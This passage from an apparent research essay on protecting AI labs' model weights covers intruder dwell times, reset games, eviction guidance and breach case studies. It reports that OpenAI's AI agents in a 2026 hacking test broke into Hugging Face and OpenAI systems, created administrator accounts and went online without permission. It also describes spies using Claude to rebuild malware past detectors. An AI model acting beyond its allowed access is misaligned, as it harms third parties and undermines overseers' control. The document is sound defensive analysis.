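Schwartau used the rule to argue for spending on detection and reaction. Writing in Times Higher Education, Schwartau made the same point as Bejtlich, that prevention eventually fails, and called reliance on it "fortress mentality". Because nobody can measure how long a network's defences will hold, Schwartau set their protection time to zero. That assumption guarantees the conclusion, because if protection is worth nothing, only faster detection and reaction are left to spend on. A lab whose barriers hold for 30 days would undervalue them. Detection time is also harder to measure than Schwartau suggested, because a lab can time its response only to alarms that go off, which leaves out any intruder it never notices.

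### Learning from attacks

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) also supports reacting. It compares a defender who studies the whole system and commits to the best fixed plan with one who starts out knowing nothing and learns from each attack.

The model represents the system as a network of steps an attacker could take, such as getting from a web server to the database behind it. The defender divides a budget among the steps. The more the defender spends on a step, the more it costs the attacker to use it, though some steps are harder to defend than others. After each attack, the learning defender sees which steps the attacker used and gradually moves money to those steps from ones that nobody has attacked.

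Over enough attacks, the attacker's average profit against the learner comes arbitrarily close to their profit against the best fixed plan, or falls below it. The learner can do much better than a planner who has misjudged what the attacker wants, because it observes where the attacks go. If only one of ten equally exposed targets is valuable to the attacker, a planner who doesn't know which one must spread the budget evenly. The attacker's return is then ten times what it would be if the planner had known.

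The result depends on the defender being able to survive each attack, see how it happened, and move money around freely. A lab protecting its weights could fail to meet all three conditions. It may not be able to survive even one theft, and Barth and colleagues say that learning is unsuited to catastrophic attacks because the defender has no next round in which to use the lesson. State intruders try to stay hidden, so the lab may not see how they got in. And while a lab can move an engineer from firewalls to logs within a week, it can't quickly repurpose an isolated data centre.

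The learner also needs many attacks. Barth and colleagues give a formula for how far it can fall short of the best plan. For a system with 100 equally defensible steps, the possible shortfall is about as large as the whole defence budget after ten attacks and about 5% of the budget after 1,000. Criminals probably attack a large company that many times, but a lab may detect only a handful of serious state operations in its lifetime. Lessons from criminal attacks may not help against a state, since one with zero-days and recruited staff will take other routes.

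Barth and colleagues also worked out when a perimeter is the best defence. If everything the attacker wants is in one place, the defender should put the entire budget into the narrowest set of steps that separates the attacker from it. For model weights, those steps may be deep inside the lab, at the interface that keeps people from copying the weights. This supports concentrating on prevention, but perhaps not at the outer edge of the network. If the attacker also gains something on the way, the defender should spread the budget. In one of their examples, the attacker gains from compromising both a database and the web server in front of it, and the defender does best by spending half the budget on each. A lab that wants to protect its research secrets as well as its weights is in this second situation, because the secrets are all over its systems.

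### If resets miss something

In the basic version of FlipIt, every reset removes the attacker completely. Real clean-ups often don't, so van Dijk and colleagues included a variant where the defender can either patch a machine or reinstall its software. Patching costs less, but it doesn't remove an attacker who got in with a zero-day. A lab that patched on schedule but never reinstalled could therefore fail to remove the intruder it was most worried about.

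Suppose each reset has a 50% chance of missing the intruder's foothold. An attacker who breaks in right after a reset then keeps control for two intervals on average instead of one, so the lab has to reset twice as often to deter them. For the $100 million break-in, that means every month instead of every two months. This assumes resets succeed or fail independently. If a foothold survived because it is hidden somewhere the lab never rebuilds, it will survive the next reset too, and resetting more often won't help. *BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) also adds insiders to the game.

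Farhang and Grossklags built incomplete resets into their version. The attacker takes over gradually, and after each reset keeps some share of the system and everything that has already leaked. The defender doesn't know how much of the system the attacker will keep, so Farhang and Grossklags assume that every share from none to all is equally likely. In one set of calculations, with the unit of time read as a month, the attacker needs 3.3 months on average for a full takeover. If a reset is as bad for the defender as losing 0.2 months of control, the defender should reset every 0.9 months. If it is as bad as losing 0.4 months, the best interval is 1.5 months, and at 0.7 months or more the defender does best not to reset at all.

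Zhang and colleagues extended FlipIt to many machines with a limited budget for resetting them, but treated the machines as independent. Machines in real networks are connected, so an intruder who keeps one machine in a lab can use it to get back into the others. Rebuilding them a few at a time could therefore leave the intruder in place indefinitely.

### If nobody knows the costs

All of these schedules depend on what a break-in costs the attacker, which the lab can only guess, and the interval between resets is proportional to that guess. A lab that expected $100 million break-ins would reset every four months, but if a bribe and a borrowed zero-day got the attacker in for $1 million, it would need to reset every 1.2 days. The value of control is just as uncertain, because governments don't publish what a rival's model is worth to them.

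Collins, Xu and Brown (2024) reviewed 80 papers that apply game theory to security in *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, and concluded that most don't deal properly with uncertainty about who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. Calculating an equilibrium usually requires knowing those things. As far as they could tell, hardly anyone uses these games to make real security decisions, though they thought every approach gave at least partial guidance. For AI labs, the models are more trustworthy on the direction of a change, such as needing fewer resets when break-ins cost attackers more, than on the exact number of days between resets.

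A defender could try to learn the right interval between clean-ups from experience. Zheng and colleagues designed a method for this that doesn't require knowing in advance how long attacks take. It relies on seeing many compromises, and their example is Facebook, which received about 600,000 logins a day from impostors. Even if a lab had that many state intrusions to learn from, following the method would mean leaving its systems alone for long periods to see how quickly intruders took them over. A defender who tries a long interval can see what would have happened with shorter ones, but one who tries a short interval learns little about longer ones, so the method keeps trying the longest interval it hasn't yet ruled out.

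## How long do state intruders go unnoticed?

The 122-day and 393-day stays in the calculations above come from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins for the victims. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days across all cases and 122 days in espionage cases.

The 14-day figure is a poor guide to how long spies go unnoticed because many of the intruders it covers are criminals. Of the groups Mandiant saw, it classed 41% as financially motivated and 16% as espionage. A ransomware gang locks a victim's files and ends its own dwell time when it demands payment, while a spy has no reason to contact the victim. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victim first learned of the break-in from the attackers.

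The median was also 122 days for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. They are the closest thing in Mandiant's data to an insider working for a state. If a foreign intelligence service recruited an engineer who already worked at a lab, that engineer would probably go unnoticed for longer, since their name and work history would be real.

A median stay of 122 days is long enough to matter for AI labs. If a victim is equally likely to find an intruder on any day, that median means 71% of intruders stay longer than 60 days, or about one model generation. The average stay would be 176 days, because a few very long stays pull it up. The number of models stolen depends on the average stay, so spies in Mandiant's data would take about 3.9 models on average, rather than the 3.0 calculated from the median.

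### Is detection getting better?

In Mandiant's reports, the median time before detection for all intrusions fell from 416 days in 2011 to 205 in 2014, 101 in 2017, 24 in 2020 and 10 in 2023. It then rose to 11 days in 2024 and 14 in 2025.

Much of the median's long fall probably reflects better monitoring, but ransomware also spread during those years and added many short intrusions. The median could have fallen even if companies had become no better at finding spies. Mandiant attributes the latest rise largely to long-running espionage and North Korean workers. The share of espionage groups among the groups it saw doubled from 8% to 16%, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that detection got worse.

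Victims were the first to spot 52% of the intrusions in 2025, up from 43% the year before. Outsiders such as police forces or security companies alerted them to 34%, and the attackers announced the remaining 14%. Excluding the intrusions that attackers announced, outsiders alerted victims to about two in five. These figures cover every kind of intruder, and victims probably find a smaller share of intrusions by spies, who try harder to hide.

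### The intruders nobody finds

Mandiant can only count intrusions that somebody noticed. If some spies stay undetected indefinitely, the true median is longer than 122 days. The table shows how much longer, again assuming that victims find the other spies at a constant daily rate.

| Share of spies nobody ever finds | Median stay of all spies |
|---|---|
| None | 122 days |
| 20% | 173 days |
| 40% | 315 days |
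| Half or more | No limit |

Nobody knows which row is right. Most targets of the American hacking operations described in leaked records never appeared in public reports, which suggests that the share could be large for the best intelligence services.

Lost evidence can also make an intruder's recorded stay too short. Investigators date first entry from the earliest trace they can find, so they miss any earlier months that left no trace. Mandiant has seen skilled intruders clear logs and disguise changes to files.

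The data may also overstate how long intruders stay. A company that catches an intruder on the second day may deal with the problem itself and never call Mandiant, so short stays like this are probably missing. Spies who took what they wanted and left before anyone noticed are missing too, and some of their stays may have been short. On balance, 122 days is more likely to be too low than too high for a top intelligence service, but the data aren't enough to be sure.

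### BRICKSTORM

In September 2025, after Mandiant investigated break-ins at law firms, software providers and other technology companies, Google reported that intruders using BRICKSTORM stayed in victims' systems for an average of 393 days. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an intruder back in. Google attributed the campaign to hackers linked to China. The SolarWinds intruders had access for 14 months, which is only slightly longer, so that operation now looks less exceptional.

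The BRICKSTORM intruders went unnoticed for so long partly because they put their backdoor on network appliances, such as the routers and remote-access gateways that connect a company to the outside world. Most companies watch their laptops and servers with endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records what each machine is doing and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. Appliances usually run their maker's own operating system, and customers can't install EDR on them.

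*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) explains that appliances are hard to examine even when investigators suspect them. They have little storage, and the backdoor runs in memory, so it may leave few files behind. An intruder on an appliance can also read passwords and other data passing through it, and may not need to touch a machine that has an alarm.

Hypervisors, the software that runs several virtual computers on one physical machine, often can't run EDR either. Mandiant describes intruders who copied a virtual computer's disk through the hypervisor without logging in to the virtual computer, so monitoring software inside it would not have detected them. A lab that puts its best monitoring on the virtual computers that hold its weights could therefore miss a thief who copies the weights through the hypervisor.

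These long stays are harder to investigate because many organisations delete logs after 90 days. In an average BRICKSTORM case, the records of the first 300 days would have been deleted by the time anyone noticed the intruder, including any record of how the intruder got in. The victim therefore can't be sure it has closed the original entry point, or prove what the intruder left alone. An AI lab in that position that produced a new model every 60 days would have to assume it had lost about six models before its surviving logs began.

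Keeping logs for longer is one of the cheaper improvements a lab could make. A 13-month archive would cover the average BRICKSTORM intrusion, though not the longer ones. Mandiant advises organisations to send logs from appliances and hypervisors to a central store immediately, so that an intruder who wipes a machine can't destroy them, and to raise an alarm when a machine unexpectedly stops sending them. It also recommends that staff search the logs routinely, since storing them isn't enough to reveal an intruder.

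Later reports describe intrusions of similar length. In December 2025 American and Canadian government agencies described one victim whose intruders had used BRICKSTORM from April 2024 until at least September 2025, about 17 months. The intruders got into the servers that manage the organisation's accounts and took cryptographic keys. In February 2026 Google reported that a group it suspected of links to China had been exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a Dell backup product since at least mid-2024. In September 2025 the group had replaced some copies of BRICKSTORM with a newer backdoor. Google couldn't tell whether the group had planned the change or was reacting to investigators. If it was reacting, publishing details of BRICKSTORM may have helped some victims find it while prompting the intruders to replace it on other victims' systems.

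### A technology company and a government test

F5 is an American company that makes equipment to direct and protect internet traffic for large organisations. In October 2025, it disclosed that a state-backed intruder had had long-term access to the systems where it develops its main product. Those systems are much like an AI lab's. The intruder took some of the product's source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet fixed. F5 discovered the intrusion on 9 August 2025, and Bloomberg reported that the hackers had been inside for at least a year.

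F5 sells security products, so it presumably knew more about intruders than most companies do. The intruder was in its development systems. An AI lab keeps its code, experiments and much of its research in such systems, so a year there would be enough to read most of what the lab's researchers wrote, even if the intruder never reached the weights.

All of these cases became public because somebody eventually found the intruder. A planned test avoids that bias, because the testers know when the intrusion started and whether anyone has noticed it. In early 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran such a test, called SILENTSHIELD, on a federal civilian agency. CISA's specialists broke in and behaved like a hostile state, without warning the target's security staff.

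The agency's staff failed to notice CISA's team for about five months. CISA concluded that the agency collected and analysed its logs poorly, relied too much on recognising known malicious tools, and had separate teams that didn't share what they saw. After CISA told a few trusted contacts at the agency about an unpatched server its team had used, the agency took more than two weeks to patch it.

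Five months is close to the 122-day median, which is some evidence that Mandiant's figure isn't badly wrong. But SILENTSHIELD is one test of one agency, and CISA ended the period of secrecy itself, so we don't know how much longer the team would have gone unnoticed.

### What has happened at AI labs

No AI lab has published figures on how long state intruders go unnoticed in its systems. Two incidents from 2026 give some idea of how quickly labs notice other kinds of unauthorised access.

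The first case involved contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a few of them exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used the models for things outside their assigned work. The access lasted several weeks and, for about two of them, included Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic found out in April, when an outsider tipped it off.

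Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors took no weights or customer data, and didn't get into the company's core networks. If "several weeks" means three, Anthropic took more than 300 times as long to learn of the access as to contain it. A better alarm could have shortened the access by weeks, far more than a faster response could have. Anthropic only had to cancel one key, and removing a state intruder with many footholds would take far longer.

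Anthropic also found a gap in its own records. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use turned off both the biological-weapons filters and the logging on the platforms where contractors rate its models, so its reviewers received nothing from those platforms. About 50,000 people had access to them. The company said the discovery made it think other, similar problems were more likely.

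In the second incident, the intruders were OpenAI's own AI agents. During a test of hacking skills in July 2026, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and into parts of OpenAI's internal systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and OpenAI's technical report on the incident give the main dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
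| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using an improvised message board and going online without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff decide not to stop the test |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has broken in |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents may be responsible, and removes accounts they created |
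| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model most responsible |

OpenAI's staff saw the first signs more than seven weeks before the company began to respond in earnest, 22 days after the June alert. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some of the early signs could have led it to act sooner.

The delay is worrying because OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert in June, and a person reviewed it and judged that the test could go on. Staff who supervise hacking tests expect suspicious behaviour, which probably made that judgement harder. An intruder could benefit from the same confusion, since constant tests of a lab's models for hacking skills produce alerts that look like break-ins.

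OpenAI's clean-up was much larger than Anthropic's. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. It also wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew they had compromised. It then began fully rebuilding the affected computing cluster, the cloud environment that managed it, a database and the storage systems. On 29 July, nine days into the response, it found and shut down one more version of a model from the family involved.

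The contractors seem to have wanted to use the models, and the agents were trying to complete a test, so both had less reason than an intelligence service to stay hidden, but the labs still took weeks to act. It would be optimistic to expect the labs to find a skilled state intruder much faster than other companies do, at least with the monitoring they had in the first half of 2026.

### Does AI help defenders more than intruders?

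Labs have better AI than almost anyone else and could use it to search for intruders, which might help them beat the 122-day median. But intruders use AI too, and the clearest evidence so far is about how it helps them avoid alarms.

Many alarms detect malware that a security company has seen before. The company publishes a signature for the malware, and security products block any file that matches it. One kind of signature is a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing the file changes its hash, so attackers have always been able to evade detection by rebuilding their tools. Rebuilding them by hand takes skilled work, which limits how often attackers do it.

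Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude, the company's own model, to keep its malware from being detected. AI agents checked whether security products had started to recognise the malware and, if so, modified and rebuilt it until the products no longer recognised it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Martin (2026) reports in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the group's activity matched that of Midnight Blizzard, which Western agencies link to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

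Anthropic concluded that AI had shifted the burden of this contest back onto defenders, because attackers could now, "at least in theory", evade new signatures faster than defenders could write them. Anthropic describes how the group worked but doesn't measure whether using AI helped it go unnoticed for longer.

State hackers could already rebuild their tools quickly. Larsen reports in *COLDRIVER Re-Tools in Four Days* that COLDRIVER, a Russian state group, replaced its malware within days after Google exposed it in May 2025. For a top service, AI may save labour more than it adds ability. It probably helps weaker groups more, because they could not have kept up that pace with their own staff.

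Rebuilt malware also isn't always as new as its hash suggests. The malware analysis company ReversingLabs received five versions of one of the Russian group's programs in 25 days, each with a different hash. Fuzzy hashing, which measures how similar files are, showed that the five were two variants of the same code. ReversingLabs says it had classified the malware weeks before Anthropic published its report. The company has a product to sell, but its example shows that a defender who looks for similarity has far less to keep up with than one who relies on exact matches.

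Some of the AI-made malware is not very good. *APT36*, by Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues, describes a group based in Pakistan that uses AI to produce large numbers of "mediocre" programs, written in unusual programming languages that security products may handle badly. Yellow's *Hackers Used Claude To Engineer 70 Antivirus Evasion Tactics, Sophos Finds* reports on a criminal crew whose AI agents built and tested more than 70 ways of getting past security software. The crew claimed rising success rates in its records, but investigators at the security company Sophos found no evidence to support them. The investigators discovered the operation because a machine in a client's network set off alerts.

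These failures are weaker evidence than they seem. Sophos could study that crew because an alarm went off, and a crew whose methods worked might still be inside a network, undetected. Mandiant's median is probably too low for the same reason.

Most attackers also seem to use AI more before they break in than afterwards. Anthropic (2026) studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. According to AI Productivity, 67% of them used AI to create malware and only 6.5% used it to move from one machine to another inside a network. Mandiant also judged that the vast majority of successful break-ins in 2025 still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. The 122-day median therefore mostly describes spies who had little help from AI once inside, and it may soon be out of date. Martin reports that in June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance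 of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence within months.

Two developments in Anthropic's report should worry labs more than rebuilt malware does. First, attackers have started using AI to look for flaws in the appliances where the BRICKSTORM intruders hid. A Chinese-speaking group had agents examining appliance software around the clock, and one of its workflows found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Second, the group found unknown flaws in a major product that companies use to detect intruders. If findings like these hold up, spies will have more places to hide that nobody monitors.

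The other is speed. Criminals using AI went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, they were copying data in bulk within hours of getting in. If stays averaged 14 days, only 12% of intruders would last the 30 days assumed earlier for reaching the weights. If AI cut those 30 days to one, 93% would last long enough. Detecting intruders within two weeks would be excellent by 2025 standards, but it would then do little to protect the current model, though it would still protect later ones.

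AI can help defenders most by reading more than people can. After Anthropic discovered the gap in its logging, it had about 133 million exchanges to check, which would take one person more than 500 years of full-time work at 30 seconds each. The company had its Claude Sonnet 5 model read every message that people had sent. The Next Web reports that the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and nearly all the rest came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

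A lab could search its access logs in much the same way, and Anthropic's "eyes on everything" plan is meant to do so. An AI that reads everything can look for odd behaviour, such as an administrator opening files at a strange hour, without relying on known malware signatures. This should be particularly useful against a spy who uses stolen passwords and no malware.

But Anthropic could run its review only because the raw transcripts still existed. AI can't search a log that an appliance never produced or that the company deleted after 90 days. AI also doesn't solve the problem OpenAI had in June, when a person dismissed a real alert. More thorough searching will probably produce more alerts, and somebody has to decide which ones justify stopping work. A lab that bought AI monitoring without first extending its logs and deciding who can halt a project would get only part of the benefit.

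Labs have an unusual way to spot spies, by watching how customers use their models. Anthropic discovered the Russian group because the group was using Claude. After finding an earlier state-sponsored campaign in September 2025, Anthropic spent ten days working out its extent while banning accounts and warning the victims. Monitoring customers only works while attackers need the lab's own service. An intelligence service running an open-weight or stolen model on its own computers could rebuild its malware without the lab seeing anything.

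## How often does throwing intruders out fail?

Detecting an intruder stops the theft only if the lab can remove every foothold. The calculations so far mostly depend on eviction working the first time. In several well-documented cases it didn't, or the intruder came back using secrets stolen before the removal. These cases are too few and too unusual to estimate a failure rate from, but they show how evictions can fail.

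### How an eviction works

Defenders who notice one foothold usually look for the others before acting, without letting the intruder know. They trace which accounts the intruder has used, which machines those accounts have logged in to, and which outside servers the intruder's programs contact. When they think they have found everything, they cut off all the intruder's access at once, replace passwords and keys, and watch for signs of a return.

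Defenders have to remove all of an intruder's footholds at once, because an intruder who keeps one can use it to create more. If an intruder has ten footholds and the defenders have a 95% chance of finding each one independently, they have only about a 60% chance of finding all ten. Careful defenders therefore also rebuild machines and replace any credentials the intruder might have seen, to remove footholds they haven't found.

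CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*, issued in May 2021, explains how American government agencies should do this. An agency first works out how far the intruder could have got. If it can't confirm that all the account activity on its SolarWinds server was innocent, it must assume that the intruder has the most powerful administrator credentials there. The removal then goes roughly like this:

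1. Disconnect the network from the internet.
2. Replace the master key that a Windows network uses to issue login tickets, then replace it again. An intruder with this key can forge tickets for any user, and the network still accepts the old key after one replacement.
3. Delete known malware and check the software on network devices, reloading clean copies if possible.
4. Cancel any suspicious devices or codes that serve as a second login step.
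5. Rebuild the machines that the intruder altered.
6. Change the passwords and keys, including those that programs and network equipment use.
7. Separate the cloud systems from the office network and clean them too.
8. Restart every machine and check that nobody has missed a step.

CISA told agencies to complete every step in order. One likely reason is that an intruder who is still connected could steal the new passwords as staff set them.

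The process would keep an agency's network offline for three to five days. CISA allowed agencies to disconnect only the compromised machines if they could identify all of them with certainty, but warned that an intruder using stolen credentials often looks like an ordinary user. For an AI lab, several days offline would interrupt research and perhaps sales, since customers use its models over the internet. A lab that could quickly separate its research network from the systems that serve its customers would lose much less during an eviction, and would probably be less tempted to delay it.

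Agencies had 90 days from discovering further activity by the intruder, or until 16 July 2021, to finish the phases that applied to them. Once back online, they were to spend another 60 days tightening control of administrator accounts and to keep watching closely, because this intruder had shown "extreme patience". A lab that took 90 days to evict an intruder and finished a new model every 60 days would produce one or two models before the eviction was complete.

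In July 2025 CISA released free software to help plan evictions. It has two parts, a database of countermeasures called COUN7ER and a web application called Playbook-NG that uses them to draw up an eviction plan (CISA, *Eviction Strategies Tool Released*, 2025). The database has more than 100 countermeasures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Unveils Eviction Strategies Tool to Aid Incident Response*. CISA hired MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to build the tool, and says it can produce a tailored plan within minutes.

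Jermaine Roebuck, who leads threat hunting at CISA, told MeriTalk that organisations had long struggled to identify the right steps and put them in the right order. The tool should make that easier, but it matches countermeasures to what investigators have already found, so it can't help evict an intruder they have missed.

### Acting early or waiting

If defenders act as soon as they find a foothold, they alert the intruder, who can then switch to a backup foothold, change tools or delete logs. Waiting may help defenders find more footholds, but the intruder can keep stealing in the meantime and may set up new ones.

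CISA's guidance doesn't discuss this dilemma. Some of the steps it recommends before the removal, such as closing network ports and tightening firewalls, could alert an intruder. That probably mattered less in May 2021, because the SolarWinds operation had been public for five months. A lab that found an intruder on its own could still surprise the intruder, so it would want to delay any visible changes until the day of the removal.

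Keeping an eviction secret also means keeping the plans off compromised systems. When the Russian group Midnight Blizzard broke into Microsoft's corporate email in late 2023, it read messages belonging to senior leaders and cybersecurity staff. Microsoft (2024) found that the group was initially looking for information about itself. A lab that planned an eviction in its ordinary email or chat could reveal the date to the intruder.

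An AI lab knows roughly when its next model will be finished, which helps it choose when to remove an intruder. It could watch the intruder for a few weeks and still remove them before the new weights exist, or keep those weights off the affected network until the intruder is gone. This works only if the intruder isn't already close to the current model's weights. If they are, each extra day of watching could let them steal the lab's most valuable file.

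### The Office of Personnel Management

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps records on federal employees, including the background investigations for security clearances. In 2014 it watched an intruder for two months, then removed them in an operation it called the "Big Bang". A second intruder was already inside and stayed for almost another year.

OPM learned of the first intruder on 20 March 2014, when the government's computer emergency team told it that data was leaving its network. It worked with the FBI, the NSA and others to watch the intruder. Meanwhile, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016), the intruder was taking documents about the systems that held the background investigations. A witness told the committee that the documents could show an attacker how the systems fitted together, and might contain account or machine names.

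OPM acted when it saw the intruder install keystroke-recording software on several database administrators' computers, according to Krebs on Security (2016), which cites the committee's full report. Jeff Wagner, OPM's director of information security operations, said in *Missed opportunities detailed ahead of personnel agency hack* (Tucker, 2016) that the risk of removing the intruder too early had passed, and that "now the risk was becoming having them in too long".

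Staff planned the operation for a three-day weekend, CBS News reported. They reset administrator accounts, replaced the user accounts the intruder had compromised, and took affected systems offline. The committee's timeline describes this intruder's removal as successful.

The second intruder had logged in 20 days earlier, posing as an employee of KeyPoint, a contractor that did background investigations. This intruder had valid credentials and had installed a backdoor. The table combines the committee's dates with those from an official timeline that FCW obtained and reported in *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015).

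| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2014 | The second intruder logs in with the contractor's credentials |
| 27 May 2014 | OPM removes the first intruder |
| June 2014 | The second intruder reaches servers that support background investigations |
| 3 July to August 2014 | The intruder copies background investigation files |
| October 2014 | The intruder moves into an Interior Department data centre that holds OPM's personnel records |
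| 15 December 2014 | The intruder copies 4.2 million personnel records |
| 26 March 2015 | The theft of fingerprint data takes place on or around this date |
| 15 April 2015 | OPM discovers suspicious traffic |

All the large thefts came after the supposedly successful eviction. The background files covered more than 21.5 million people, and the second intruder also took the fingerprints of 5.6 million of them. In July 2014, while that intruder was copying the background files, OPM responded to press reports about the first intruder by saying that no personal information had been stolen.

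OPM discovered the second intruder 323 days after the Big Bang, its operation to remove the first, when a contract employee traced outgoing data to a suspicious web address. If an AI lab missed an intruder for that long and finished a new model every 60 days, the intruder could copy about five models completed after the lab thought it was clean.

It isn't obvious whether the OPM case counts as a failed eviction. If the two intruders were unrelated, OPM removed one and failed to detect the other. If they worked together, the eviction was incomplete. The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) concluded that the breaches were "likely connected and possibly coordinated", which makes the second reading more plausible. The loss would have been the same either way, so a lab that has just removed one intruder should keep searching for another.

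OPM's experience also gives a rough way to weigh waiting against acting early. OPM watched the first intruder for 68 days, and the second kept access for 323 days after the first was removed. Assuming every day of access does equal harm, watching for 68 days is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of missing a second intruder like this one by at least 21 percentage points. Watching one intruder for two months did not help OPM find the other. The calculation is crude, because defenders can block some thefts while they watch, but it suggests that long waits are worthwhile only if they reveal many new footholds.

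In early 2015 OPM began requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code or card, in addition to a password for remote logins. The committee concluded that this would have stopped the intruder's continued access, and noted that the government had long required agencies to do it. If the rule had been in force during the Big Bang, the contractor's stolen password might have become useless even though nobody knew the intruder had it.

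The committee's broader view that the breach was preventable is more open to dispute. OPM's acting director, Beth Cobert, disagreed with much of the report. The committee's senior Democrat, Elijah Cummings, refused to support it, partly because he thought it neglected the role of contractors, but neither his objection nor Cobert's changes the dates of the thefts.

OPM's second eviction was much quicker. The agency deployed new malware protection on 17 April 2015, and by its own timeline the hackers were out by 24 April. A former Homeland Security official told FCW that this seemed rather quick, and that it was easier to be sure the malware was gone than that the hackers were. Removing the hackers also couldn't undo the theft. Krebs on Security cites a Washington Post report that the CIA withdrew officers from its Beijing embassy because the stolen records could help China identify them.

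### Intruders who resist or return

A defender who finds every foothold may still have trouble if the intruder responds during the removal. In November 2014 the NSA spent about 24 hours trying to remove hackers from the State Department's unclassified network. Whenever the defenders cut the malware's link to its control server, the intruders set up another. Defense One's *Once Stealthy, Russian Hackers Now Go Toe to Toe with US Defenders* (2017) quotes the NSA's deputy director, Richard Ledgett, calling it "hand-to-hand combat within a network". Ledgett dated the fight to 2015, but the NSA later confirmed the 2014 date to Nextgov (*NSA Engaged in Massive Battle with Russian Hackers in 2014*, 2017).

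The State Department had shut down its email for a weekend, supposedly for maintenance. A former official said the maintenance was a "cover story" to avoid warning the intruders, according to a Washington Post extract in Atlantic Council's *It Took ‘Hand to Hand’ Cyber Combat*. The NSA also had help that an AI lab couldn't count on. An allied intelligence service had hacked the Russians' computers and the security cameras in their workspace, and the NSA could see some of the intruders' next moves as they prepared them. The removal still took a day of continuous work.

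Evicting the hackers may have taken much longer. In early 2015, Homeland Security Today's *Months Later, Hackers Still Inside State Department's Network* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that investigators were still seeing signs of hackers three months after the department had disclosed the breach. Whenever investigators blocked one of their tools, the hackers altered it slightly and tried again. Later accounts say the NSA won, "eventually" according to Defense One, but don't make clear whether some footholds survived the November fight or the hackers got back in afterwards. Anyone who counted the State Department as a success the day after that fight might have had to revise the count by February.

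These intruders also reacted differently from earlier ones to being discovered. Kevin Mandia, then head of the security company FireEye, said Russian hackers had usually retreated when investigators arrived, but from about August 2014 they stayed. Defenders who expect discovered intruders to leave may do too little to force them out.

Stolen data can also give an evicted intruder a way back. In late November 2023, the hacking group Midnight Blizzard tried common passwords on many Microsoft accounts and got in through an old test account. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024 and began cutting off the group's access. A week later, Microsoft said it had no evidence that the group had reached any source code.

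By March, however, the group was using information from the stolen emails to get into some of the company's source code repositories and internal systems, Microsoft (2024) reported. It had also increased its attempts to guess passwords in February, in some cases to ten times January's already high level. Some of the stolen emails contained passwords or keys that customers had shared with Microsoft, which put the customers' systems at risk too.

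In April 2024, CISA's *ED 24-02* ordered affected federal agencies to replace any credentials that the emails might have exposed. Agencies had until 30 April, 109 days after Microsoft detected the intrusion, to reset those known or suspected to have been exposed.

The group could have got back in using only stolen secrets, so its return doesn't necessarily mean that Microsoft missed a hidden program in January. Searching Microsoft's machines could not have removed copies of those secrets already in Russia. To prevent this, a lab would have to change every secret an intruder could have read, including those in old emails, chat messages and code. If it had already deleted the logs of what the intruder read, the safe choice would be to change all of them.

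Early detection seems to have helped T-Mobile avoid a long fight. Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, broke into at least nine major American telecommunications companies, including Verizon and AT&T, and targeted the phones of politicians such as Donald Trump (Gallagher, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, 2026). T-Mobile's staff found the hackers in 2024 after months of searching for suspicious activity. Its security chief, Jeff Simon, and three colleagues then went to a data centre near Seattle and cut the cable of a compromised machine (SC Media, *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers*, 2026).

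Cutting a cable works when the intruder depends on one machine and the defenders know which one it is. T-Mobile largely avoided a widespread breach, so it probably had far less to remove than a company where hackers had been spreading for a year. Its success doesn't show whether Salt Typhoon is out of the other companies' networks.

The hackers may have other ways to reach those networks. A congressional investigation found that three Chinese state-owned telecommunications firms still had equipment, data centre space and network connections in the United States despite federal crackdowns (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). A network belonging to one of these firms appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. This suggests that removing the hackers from one company leaves in place much of what they use to attack, though it doesn't mean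 they are still inside the American companies.

Another Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, built a new hacking network after an American crackdown on its previous one, according to *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The crackdown targeted the hackers' own tools, so it isn't an example of a failed eviction from a victim. But it shows that a state-backed group can recover from a setback and carry on, which a lab should also expect after an eviction.

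### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

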